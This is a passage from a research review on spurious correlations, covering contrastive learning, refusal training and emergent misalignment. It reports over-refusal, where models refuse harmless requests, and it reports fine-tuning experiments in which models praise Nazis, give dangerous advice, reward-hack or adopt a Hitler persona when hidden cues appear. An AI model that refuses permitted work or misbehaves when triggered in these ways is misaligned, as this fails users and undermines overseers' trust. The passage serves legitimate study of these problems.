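| Full method | 88.5% | 90.9% | 88.8% | 89.9% |

Choosing pairs by class alone gave no improvement on Waterbirds, even though it used the correct labels. Most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land, so an encoder could still satisfy most comparisons by using the background. The full method raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy by five or six points.

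Part of the gain may come from how often the method uses rare images. The few birds on unusual backgrounds supply nearly all the positives and negatives for the other images. The method also trains its classifier on these rare images, so it gives them much more influence, as reweighting does. The comparison with pairs chosen by class can't separate this effect from that of the contrastive loss, because it changes both.

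Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of wrong guesses by giving the method the true colours of the coloured digits, then replacing a quarter of them with random ones. Worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2%.

### When destroying information helps

*Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) argues that when one encoder has to serve several tasks, it can be acceptable for an alteration to remove what a later task needs, contrary to a common view. The paper points out that developers often turn only some of their training images grey, whereas if they wanted the encoder to ignore colour, it would be simpler to turn all of them grey. It suggests that altering a feature some of the time stops that feature from suppressing others but still lets the encoder learn it.

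They tested the idea with a second network that learns to make limited changes to the inputs so that the contrastive task is as hard as possible. On photographs with digits printed over them, this network often made the digits unreadable. Yet the encoder learned both features better than it did with the standard alterations, with accuracy of 69.3% instead of 58.8% on the objects and 94.3% instead of 86.7% on the digits.

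The difference was larger for recordings of spoken digits over background noise. The encoder reached 60.8% accuracy on the digits and 97.0% on the type of noise. These scores were 10.1% and 47.2% with one set of standard audio alterations, and 53.6% and 43.3% with another. For letters printed on photographs, accuracy on the letters rose from 94.1% to 96.9%, but accuracy on the objects fell from 74.8% to 71.9%. The standard alterations were slightly better on photographs with nothing added.

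Tamkin and colleagues also prove that when a linear encoder has partly learned a feature, adding noise to that feature makes the next training step improve the encoder's learning of features it has not yet learned well. The proof requires the weights to stay small, and all four of their datasets are artificial.

Hamidieh and colleagues blame alterations that destroy the class. Their results seem to contradict these because the alterations hide different features. The learned alterations mostly hid the printed digit, the easier feature, which had been suppressing the object. Random crops of Waterbirds images hide the bird, the harder feature, and leave the background for the encoder to use.

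### What separates helpful pairs from harmful ones

The example of the cow, the camel and the penguin shows how much the choice of pairs matters. The table compares two encoders, one that detects only the ground and one that detects only the animal. Similarity is 1 when the detected feature matches and −0.5 when it differs, and the temperature is still 0.5. If an alteration hides the feature an encoder detects, that encoder gives all three candidates the same similarity to the anchor, so the loss is 1.10.

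| Pairs for a cow on grass | Loss using only the ground | Loss using only the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Two crops of the cow; negatives on sand and snow | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| The same, but one negative is also on grass | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Alterations hide the ground in half of the comparisons | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Alterations hide the animal in half of the comparisons | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Positive is a cow on sand; both negatives are on grass | 3.72 | 0.09 |

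Pairs help when an encoder can match them by the core feature but not by the irrelevant one. In the top row either feature works, so the encoder will probably learn whichever is easier. Either feature also worked for the printed digits and the captions about ducks, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not change that, however often the captions mention emotion. Correct-N-Contrast creates the situation in the bottom row, and small crops can create the one in the row above it.

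The developer still has to know which feature is core. Pairs that always match cows across different landscapes would produce an encoder that recognises cows well but is bad at telling grass from sand, so it would work poorly if someone later used it to classify landscapes.

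## Refusal training: when harmless wording becomes a reason to refuse

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the training data can have the same gap as the edited captions, where one kind of wording appeared with only one label. They start with a language model trained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it on thousands of requests with suitable answers. In safety fine-tuning, they add harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. The model has to learn from this mixture which requests to answer.

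The core feature here is harmful intent, and the irrelevant feature can be any phrase that has no bearing on intent. Suppose a developer combines 20,000 ordinary requests with 1,000 harmful ones, and 20 of the harmful ones contain the words "help me create a video":

| Request | With the phrase | Without the phrase | Response in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 980 | Refusal |
| Harmless | 0 | 20,000 | Answer |

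In this invented dataset the phrase is in partial exposure, because it appears only with refusals. A model could refuse every request containing the phrase without making a training error, and would then refuse to help someone with a wedding video. The model doesn't need the phrase, because intent already separates the refusals from the answers, but the kernel models didn't need shape either. Unlike the kernel models, a language model has seen the phrase in many harmless texts before fine-tuning. It is unclear how much those texts help, because they rarely involved a choice between answering and refusing.

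### Too many safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with responses. They fine-tuned two models from Meta's LLaMA family and a third model, Falcon. Without safety examples, a LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples (2 to 5% of the mixture) was enough to make responses much less harmful, and scores on standard tests of ability did not fall.

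They also tried 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with exaggerated caution. Bianchi and colleagues guess that the training data had too few harmless requests of this kind (the empty cell in the table). Their experiment doesn't test that guess. Going from 100 to 2,000 safety examples also raised their share of the training data from 0.5% to 9%, which could make a model more likely to refuse prompts regardless of wording.

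### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, usually one that sounds sensitive. Researchers measure it as the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe five common test sets:

| Test set | Harmless requests | How its makers produced them |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Written by hand |
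| OKTest | 300 | Generated by GPT-4, then reviewed by people |
| CoCoNot | 379 | Written by hand, then extended with GPT-4 |
| OR-Bench | 1,319 | Generated and checked by language models |
| PHTest | 3,269 | Generated by a search program and checked by GPT-4 |

The simplest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Another is to have a second language model classify each response. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses a model to sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal.

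Either of the two methods can give the higher refusal rate. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) used both to score responses to a mixture of harmless, harmful and controversial prompts. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by phrase search and 20.9% by the judge, because the model often apologises and then answers. Claude Opus 5, which tends to refuse in a conversational tone, had a rate of 7.0% by phrase search and 11.5% by the judge.

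The same paper finds the older over-refusal tests nearly saturated for the models it examined, so they no longer separate them well. On other tests the rates vary enormously. Anthropic's own figures for harmless requests, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, are far below 1%, while *RefusalBench* (2026) reports very high rates on harmless biology research prompts:

| Model | Harmless requests | Refused |
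|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's own test | 0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own test | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hard part of OR-Bench | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 biology prompts, five times each | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 biology prompts, five times each | 91.7% |

Twelve prompts are too few for a general estimate, and the tests differ too much to rank the models. Anthropic says that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That can be true on Anthropic's own test even though Opus 5 fails to answer almost a quarter of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

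Some refusals come from separate filters rather than the model's training. On those OR-Bench prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests and Opus 5 itself refused 6.2%. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), a filter stopped nearly all the questions in a test of rare-disease diagnosis before the model wrote anything, while Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none of them. The over-refusal rate of a finished product is therefore a poor guide to what refusal training does. Experiments that compare a model before and after fine-tuning are more informative.

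### What remains when the harm is removed

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the harmless content that models learn to refuse. For each harmful request in a safety dataset, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events, then rewrite the request with as few changes as possible so that only those events remained. A request about stealing papers from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving documents from it legally and securely. If GPT-4o would not answer the new version, they repeated the step. They call the results refusal triggers.

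They also had GPT-4o move each trigger further from the original in three steps, by rewording it, by dropping a detail, and by dropping as much as it liked. They then fine-tuned two models on refusals mixed with ordinary requests and answers, giving the refusals a weight of 0.2 and the answers 0.8. One was a version of Llama 3 with its earlier refusal training largely undone, and the other was the chat version of Llama 2. For Llama 2 they used a variant of the training in which a few agreeable words come before each refusal. The table gives the share of requests refused:

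| Test requests | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Many details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

The models refused less often as the requests became less similar to the harmful originals. But rewording alone made almost no difference, so the models seem to have reacted more to the requests' topics than to particular phrases. They refused even the least similar versions far more often than before training. When Xue and colleagues trained on refusals alone, Llama 3 refused at least 96% of every kind of request. This is weak evidence about what triggers refusals, because a model trained that way can fit its data by refusing everything.

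They then looked at the internal states of Llama 2 after it had been trained on refusals alone. For each harmless request in Koala, a set of everyday chat prompts, they took the representation at the last token (a word or piece of a word) in every layer from the 15th onwards. They measured its cosine similarity to the representations of the triggers and averaged over the layers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The requests that Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers than the requests it answered, whether they used the 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest triggers.

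This fits their account, but it doesn't show that closeness caused the refusals. The model refused about 95% of the triggers themselves. If its state at the last token already reflects the decision to refuse, then any two requests it is about to refuse will have similar states there, whatever they are about. This is more likely given that *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's request and refusal at the tokens after it. Measuring the similarities before fine-tuning would have avoided the problem.

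### Matched harmless requests as a remedy

If the trouble is an empty cell, the obvious remedy is to fill it. Xue and colleagues trained models to answer the triggers, using 248 of them in place of about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. In some runs they replaced ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that pass an automatic check for harm. The first three columns of figures are refusals of harmless requests, and the last is the share of harmful requests in a test called SORRY-Bench that the models did not refuse:

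| Model and training | Koala | School maths | OR-Bench, hard | Harmful, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuned with Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuned with triggers | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with Alpaca | 6.7% | 0% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with triggers | 4.4% | 0% | 57.1% | 25.3% |
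| Qwen2.5, before | 3.3% | 0% | 10.4% | 90.7% |
| Fine-tuned with Alpaca | 43.3% | 30.4% | 99.6% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned with triggers | 15.0% | 0% | 51.6% | 4.9% |

The triggers greatly reduced over-refusal, but the models also responded to more harmful requests. After reinforcement learning, the share of harmful requests they responded to tripled. The paper says that the remedy brings refusals of harmless requests below their level before training, but its results for ordinary fine-tuning don't support this. On Koala, for instance, Llama 3 refused four times as many requests as before training.

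The match with the harmful data seems to matter. When the model was trained to answer looser versions of the triggers, with one detail dropped, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, close to the result with Alpaca. With many details dropped, refusals reached 60.3%. Meanwhile, the share of harmful requests not refused fell from 8.0% to about 4%.

All of these figures come from searching for refusal phrases. By this count, Llama 2 refused only 4.9% of the hard OR-Bench prompts before the new training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as judge and found that the same chat model complied with only 26% of a held-out part of those prompts. The two groups may have prompted the model differently, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the 4.9% figure.

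Other attempts to train models on harmless prompts that look harmful have had mixed results. Lu and colleagues added such prompts from XSTest to 21,000 other training examples. One version of Qwen2.5 then answered 53% of OR-Bench instead of 34%, but Llama 3 stayed at 59%, and a smaller Qwen2.5 fell from 72% to 69%. The models still refused 16 to 26% of XSTest prompts, although the test overlapped with their training data. Chen, Hao and colleagues used a much larger share of these prompts, 100 of 500 examples. Llama 2 then answered 66% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 26%, while Gemma fell from 62% to 58%.

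Chen, Hao and colleagues suggest that refusals have an outsized influence because they are so alike. Each training example shifts the model's weights in some direction. The shifts from refusals point in similar directions and add up, whereas those from helpful answers are scattered. They also find that the refusal shifts align more closely with refusing the look-alikes than with answering them. When they removed the shared refusal directions from the look-alikes' shifts and added a contrastive loss, Llama 2 answered 77% of them.

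The contrastive part uses pairs like those that helped in the previous section. Before safety fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues train with a contrastive loss that treats a harmful request and a harmless look-alike as different, and two requests of the same kind as alike. Because the look-alikes contain the same alarming words as the harmful requests, an encoder can't use those words to separate the two kinds. With this added step, Llama 3 answered 85% of OR-Bench prompts instead of 59%, but scored slightly lower on most tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

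### How close this is to partial exposure

A direct test would train two models on equal numbers of harmful requests, with a phrase in some of one model's requests and in none of the other's. The difference in how often they answer harmless requests with the phrase would be the EvR. The nearest experiment is by Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*. They split each refusal into a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons that follow it. In one version of the data, only harmful requests containing "drug" got the stock sentence, while the rest got reasons alone. Four other versions did the same with "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They tested each model on 50 harmless requests per word. The last column averages the four models whose stock sentence went with a different word:

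| Word in the harmless request | Answered, no stock sentence | Answered, sentence tied to this word | Answered, sentence tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

For every word, the model answered least often when the stock sentence was paired with that word. The large fall for "money" also occurred when the sentence was paired with other words, so it is mostly a general effect. The word-specific part of the fall averages 11 percentage points, or five or six requests out of 50. This is good evidence that linking a word to refusal in training makes the model refuse more harmless requests containing that word. *Safety Mirage* (2025) proposes the same link for models that read images and text, and compares the words to misleading backgrounds in photographs.

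But the cells did not change in this experiment, because all five words appeared in the same harmful requests throughout and only the form of the response varied. Kim and Kim also kept the requests fixed in the main comparison. A Llama 3.1 model answered 39% of the safe XSTest prompts after training with the stock sentence and reasons, but 71% after training with reasons alone. In one test of harmful requests, it complied with 2% after either kind of training. In another, it complied with 2% after training with the stock sentence and reasons, and 6% after training with reasons alone. Counts of phrases in the training requests could not have predicted the 32-point difference on safe prompts.

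Repetition appears to be part of the cause. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons lowered the figure from 71% to 44%, although the sentence is not a refusal. With fifteen different stock sentences, the figure was 55%. The effect may be weaker in current models, since *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) finds fixed templates in the refusals of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 but more varied, reasoned refusals in newer models.

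Refusals can also spread to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, without any particular phrase triggering them. Lu and colleagues use a kernel to estimate how much training on one request changes the response to another. They find high similarity between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes throughout safety fine-tuning, and trace it to the model's original training. Spreading refusals by similarity is exemplar-like behaviour, and it fits the trigger results, in which rewording hardly mattered. It would happen even if every phrase in the harmful requests also appeared in some harmless ones.

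A model may also learn a general policy of caution. Llama 3 refused 96% of school maths problems after fine-tuning with Alpaca, and similarity to triggers is an unlikely explanation because these problems have little in common with harmful requests. After reinforcement learning with the same data, it refused none of them but still refused nearly all the hard OR-Bench prompts, so general caution can't fully explain its refusals either. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that models sometimes refuse requests that their internal states represent as harmless, but this doesn't settle whether a phrase or a general policy led to those refusals.

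Finally, some of the "harmless" requests are ambiguous. Lu and colleagues count a question about eliminating jobs at a company as harmless and one about "terminating people I don't like" as harmful, though a manager might ask either. Xue and colleagues accept a trigger as harmless if GPT-4o answers it, so GPT-4o's answers determine which of another model's refusals count as mistakes. A refusal of such a request may reflect a different threshold for harm, and filling the empty cell would then change that threshold as well as remove a spurious association.

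## Diluting harmful training data with harmless data

Fine-tuning can teach a model to misbehave, and adding harmless examples to the training data may tie the misbehaviour to an irrelevant feature instead of removing it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on programming answers with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. They usually test for it with eight open-ended questions, on subjects such as boredom or making money quickly. A second language model then labels the clearly harmful answers as misaligned.

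In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of preventing this, including mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones. The models then did well on the eight questions, but some of the misbehaviour returned when the questions resembled the harmful training data. The researchers call misbehaviour that depends on such a cue "conditional misalignment".

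### Poisonous fish recipes

In the simplest test, every fish or seafood recipe in the training data contained something poisonous or dangerous, and no other recipe did. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes. They then asked the models each of the eight questions in its ordinary form and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

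GPT-4o fine-tuned on data containing 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. On three sea-themed versions that the researchers selected, the rates of misaligned answers were 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7%, with 100 answers sampled for each. The model's accuracy on a general truthfulness test was the same as before fine-tuning.

The results for GPT-4.1 are less clear-cut. The main text gives a rate of zero on ordinary questions for every mixture. But the appendix reports misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 to several of these questions even with 10% poisonous recipes, so dilution did not fully hide the problem in that model.

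The sea-themed questions are also more specific than the ordinary ones, and any added detail might have changed the answers. Mai and Kaczér (2026) checked this in *ContextLift* when they repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of ordinary questions, 7.5% of those with an unrelated everyday sentence added and 17.8% of those with a sea-related cue, so the topic mattered. But the rate was even higher, at 25.3%, when the added sentence was about cooking, although four fifths of the recipes in training were harmless.

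### Which cells are empty

These are the counts for the 20% mixture, as Mai and Kaczér give them:

| Dish | Poisonous recipe | Harmless recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Fish or seafood | 1,200 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0 | 4,800 |

Two cells are empty because the training data contain no harmless fish recipes and no poisonous recipes without fish. The presence of fish therefore perfectly predicts whether a recipe is poisonous, and a model that poisons only fish dishes has learned exactly the pattern in the data. Adding more harmless beef and vegetable recipes would only make that pattern clearer.

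The association becomes spurious when the model extends it to requests that have nothing to do with recipes. The same data can also be arranged by topic and kind of request:

| Request | About fish or the sea | About anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1,200, all poisonous | 4,800, all harmless |
| Open question | None | None |

This matches the zero-shot condition of Dasgupta and colleagues, with the topic in place of colour and the kind of request in place of shape. Rule-based and exemplar-based learners would both misbehave on a sea-themed question, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

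The bottom row is empty only in the fine-tuning data. GPT-4o's earlier training almost certainly included harmless conversations about the sea, which may be why the model misbehaved in only a small share of its answers.

### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations, which differ from the code in subject and format. Their cue was an instruction to answer in a code-like template, which they put in the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's request.

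With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions was at most 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. With the template, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% at 20% insecure code, and 25.0% and 43.3% at 90%. A small share of ordinary conversations was therefore enough to make misaligned answers rare on the standard test, but even 20% insecure code produced much of the misbehaviour seen with the template at 90%. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice.

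In this dataset, every programming request has a code-like format and an insecure answer, while the conversations have neither. This is the cue-conflict condition, so a misaligned answer to an open question in a code template suggests that the model relied on the format.

Mai and Kaczér could not reproduce this result on Qwen2.5-7B. After the model was trained on mixtures with 5% or 20% insecure code, at most 2.4% of its answers with the coding cue were misaligned. But even undiluted insecure code had little effect on that model, so there was little misbehaviour for dilution to hide.

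### How harmless examples strengthen a cue

Dilution can make misbehaviour depend more on a cue that appears only in the harmful examples. Suppose that a model's tendency to misbehave is the sum of the weights of the features present in an example. All the training examples share one feature, and the harmful ones also have the cue. The harmful examples have a target of 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit them, and the minimum-norm fit is 0.5 for each. The harmless examples have a target of 0, so adding them forces the shared feature's weight to 0 and the cue's weight to 1.

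| | Harmful examples only | With harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the shared feature | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight of the cue | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output for a question with the shared feature only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output for a question with both | 1 | 1 |
| Output for a question with the cue only | 0.5 | 1 |

If the shared feature is very general, such as being a request for help, the test questions have it too. Dilution then removes the misbehaviour on ordinary questions but leaves it unchanged on those with the cue. If the shared feature is the training task itself, the test questions lack it, and dilution doubles the effect of the cue.

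Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, propose a regression model of this kind and report several cases in which dilution made a cue more powerful. In one, they trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking (satisfying the test for a task without doing the task properly), each with a system prompt that asked for this behaviour. When all 970 training examples were of this kind, the model gave 6.7% misaligned answers under the same system prompt, about as many as before training. When only 20% (about 194) were, and the rest were the model's own normal answers under an ordinary system prompt, the rate was 15.7%. Under the ordinary system prompt, the rate did not change.

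Another experiment rules out longer training as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists from the unaltered model, addressed to other users or to nobody, the second copy answered 72.0% of Michael's questions in German and never answered anyone else in German. Training for as many steps on the original 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

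Dilution is not always necessary, since another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit from 100,000 such lists with no contrasting data. Dilution also does not always strengthen a cue. In the insecure-code mixtures, cued misbehaviour rose on average with the share of insecure code, although for some questions it peaked at an intermediate share.

### Harmless training afterwards

A developer who discovers misbehaviour late can train the model again on harmless data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the code template, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. The original GPT-4o gave none with the template.

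This is less serious than the ratio suggests, because 0.41% of the 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs) is about ten. Mixing the data had left a rate of 22.3% with the same cue, so later training was far more effective here, though it didn't remove the misbehaviour completely. Dubiński and colleagues also found some remaining cued misbehaviour in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and when they used a second source of harmless data.

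Recovery can also depend on an irrelevant feature. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few harmless examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misbehaviour and recovery. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is more fragile than earlier work implied.

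### Giving permission in the prompt

Inoculation prompting changes the harmful training examples by adding an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable. Developers leave the instruction out when they deploy the model. The idea is that training will change the model's general behaviour less because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour in the examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

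Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterwards. But training with such an instruction also associates it perfectly with bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Bejjani in which the instructions that best prevented misbehaviour were also the strongest cues for it later.

Other instructions can also act as cues. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against insecure code by telling it to be malicious. They found that instructions about writing code brought the misbehaviour back, even one that asked for secure code. In a similar experiment with GPT-4.1, Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers with harmless instructions to be truthful or honest. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code.

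They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against data that make a model claim to be Hitler when a user asks for a particular answer format. The model made this claim in 31% of responses without inoculation, and in 1% or less in seven of ten training runs with it. But repeating the inoculation instruction brought the rate to nearly 100%, and even instructions with the opposite meaning sometimes triggered the claim. Inoculation doesn't explain all of this, since one harmless instruction about roleplay raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation. When they inoculated with a different instruction, only close paraphrases of it brought the Hitler persona back.

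The source of the training answers also makes a difference. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. They compared off-policy data, written by another model, with on-policy data, written by the model itself. They also tested reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions when the training instruction was present:

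| Model trained | Training answers | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which the researchers removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The same answers with the reasoning left in | 3.1% |

On-policy data nearly halved the rate for GPT-4.1 and also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. About 12 of DeepSeek-V3.1's 15 points of improvement came before the training data included any reasoning. Answers written after reasoning may differ in some useful way, or the empty markers left in place of the reasoning may have helped, as Dubiński and colleagues suggest.

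These results are compatible with those of MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning. They trained on the model's own outputs, included reasoning and tested without the inoculation instruction. Dubiński and colleagues stress that all the interventions they studied reduce misbehaviour overall, often both with and without the cue, and may still be worth using. They describe their tests as small and artificial, and did not try reinforcement learning.

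Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, confirmed that inoculation prompting leaves unexpected cues. Their alternative replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights already trained to produce the bad behaviour. The developer keeps the adapter attached and unchanged while the model trains on the task, then removes it. The basic version left fewer and weaker cues than an instruction, but the model also kept less of the behaviour the researchers wanted it to learn.

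### Filling the empty cell

Mai and Kaczér describe conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. Their harmful data consist of bad advice about computer security, law or medicine. Users often describe a situation before making a request, and in these data situations from the chosen field never come with a good answer. Ordinary harmless examples can't correct this because they don't mention the field.

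The remedy, ContextLift, copies the opening sentences of randomly chosen training messages and attaches them to harmless requests that already have good answers. A question about a film might then follow a remark about security alerts on a laptop. The developer doesn't need to know which examples are harmful or what field they come from.

Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad advice and added 1,080 harmless ones. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers when a sentence from the same field came before an open question:

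| Harmless examples added | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them repeated unchanged | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half repeated with a sentence from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half repeated with a sentence from the bad-advice data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Filling the cell removed most of the misbehaviour that remained after adding ordinary examples. The models still gave bad advice in at least 92% of answers when asked directly about the field, so they had learned to rely more on the request than on the situation. Sentences from everyday chat also helped a great deal, although they left the cell for the field empty. The copies with these sentences may have taught the model to give less weight to the text before a request.

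Some cued questions could be read as requests for advice in the field of the training data, where the model had learned to give bad advice. When Mai and Kaczér counted only clearly general questions, they found the same pattern, and ContextLift reduced the rate for medicine from 52.4% to 10.6%. The method covers only cues that occur in the training messages, and they tested it on one small model.

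### A rule about the cue, or similarity to examples

A model with conditional misalignment may have learned a rule such as "misbehave when the answer goes in a code template", or it may misbehave more as requests become more similar to the harmful examples. The results from the recipe and code mixtures are consistent with both explanations, and other experiments give mixed evidence.

Clarke and colleagues came closest to a direct test with a small image classifier. They put a white patch on the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7, and they included unpatched, correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The wrong label could then depend on the patch or on the digit, as in cue conflict, and the network labelled only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. They then added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4. Now only the patch explained the wrong label, and the figure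 rose to 60.5%.

The new data match partial exposure, with the patch as the core feature. A learner that only weighed similar examples would have equal support for both answers before and after the addition, so the increase suggests that the network partly learned a rule. This evidence is not decisive, because the kernel models described earlier would also shift towards the patch to fit the added digits.

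*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for similarity. They inoculated two Qwen2.5 models against bad advice, then tried many system prompts. The smaller model gave 1.2% misaligned answers without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation instruction. Across all the prompts, the rate of misaligned answers tended to rise with the similarity between the model's internal state and its average state on the training examples. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Similarity between the texts of the prompts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

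We would expect an exemplar-based learner to respond gradually like this. But Kwon and colleagues measured the model's internal state just before it answered, when that state may already reflect a tendency to misbehave. The refusal triggers present the same difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that their results are only correlations, which a model applying a rule with varying confidence could also produce.

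A version of Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment could separate the two explanations. It would vary the format of the programming requests, all of which have insecure answers, and keep the ordinary conversations harmless. With 6,000 examples, the training sets could look like this:

| Condition | Conversations, plain format | Programming, plain format | Programming, code template |
|---|---|---|---|
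| Zero-shot | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Partial exposure | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Cue conflict | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

The test would put open questions into the code template, treating the kind of request as the core feature and the template as the irrelevant one. EvR would be calculated from the shares of harmless answers. A value near zero would indicate a rule-based model, and a clearly positive value would indicate an exemplar-based one. Misbehaviour unrelated to the format would occur in both conditions and largely cancel out. The cue-conflict condition, which is closest to the mixtures Dubiński and colleagues used, would give the feature-level bias.

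## Using these measures to check a model before deployment

Dasgupta and colleagues suggest using feature-level bias and EvR as diagnostics, citing *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; published as a conference paper in 2019). A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model so users can see how well it works, for whom and under what conditions.

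### What a model card asks for

The developer states what the model is for, then lists the factors that might change its performance. Mitchell and colleagues divide these into groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and surroundings such as lighting. On the model card, the developer reports results for each factor and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible. The developer also names factors that probably matter but couldn't be tested, for instance because the test photographs had no labels for skin type.

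Their sample card for a smile detector, trained on CelebA, shows why combinations of attributes, such as age and gender, matter. The detector missed more smiles among men than among women. But when it reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for any other group.

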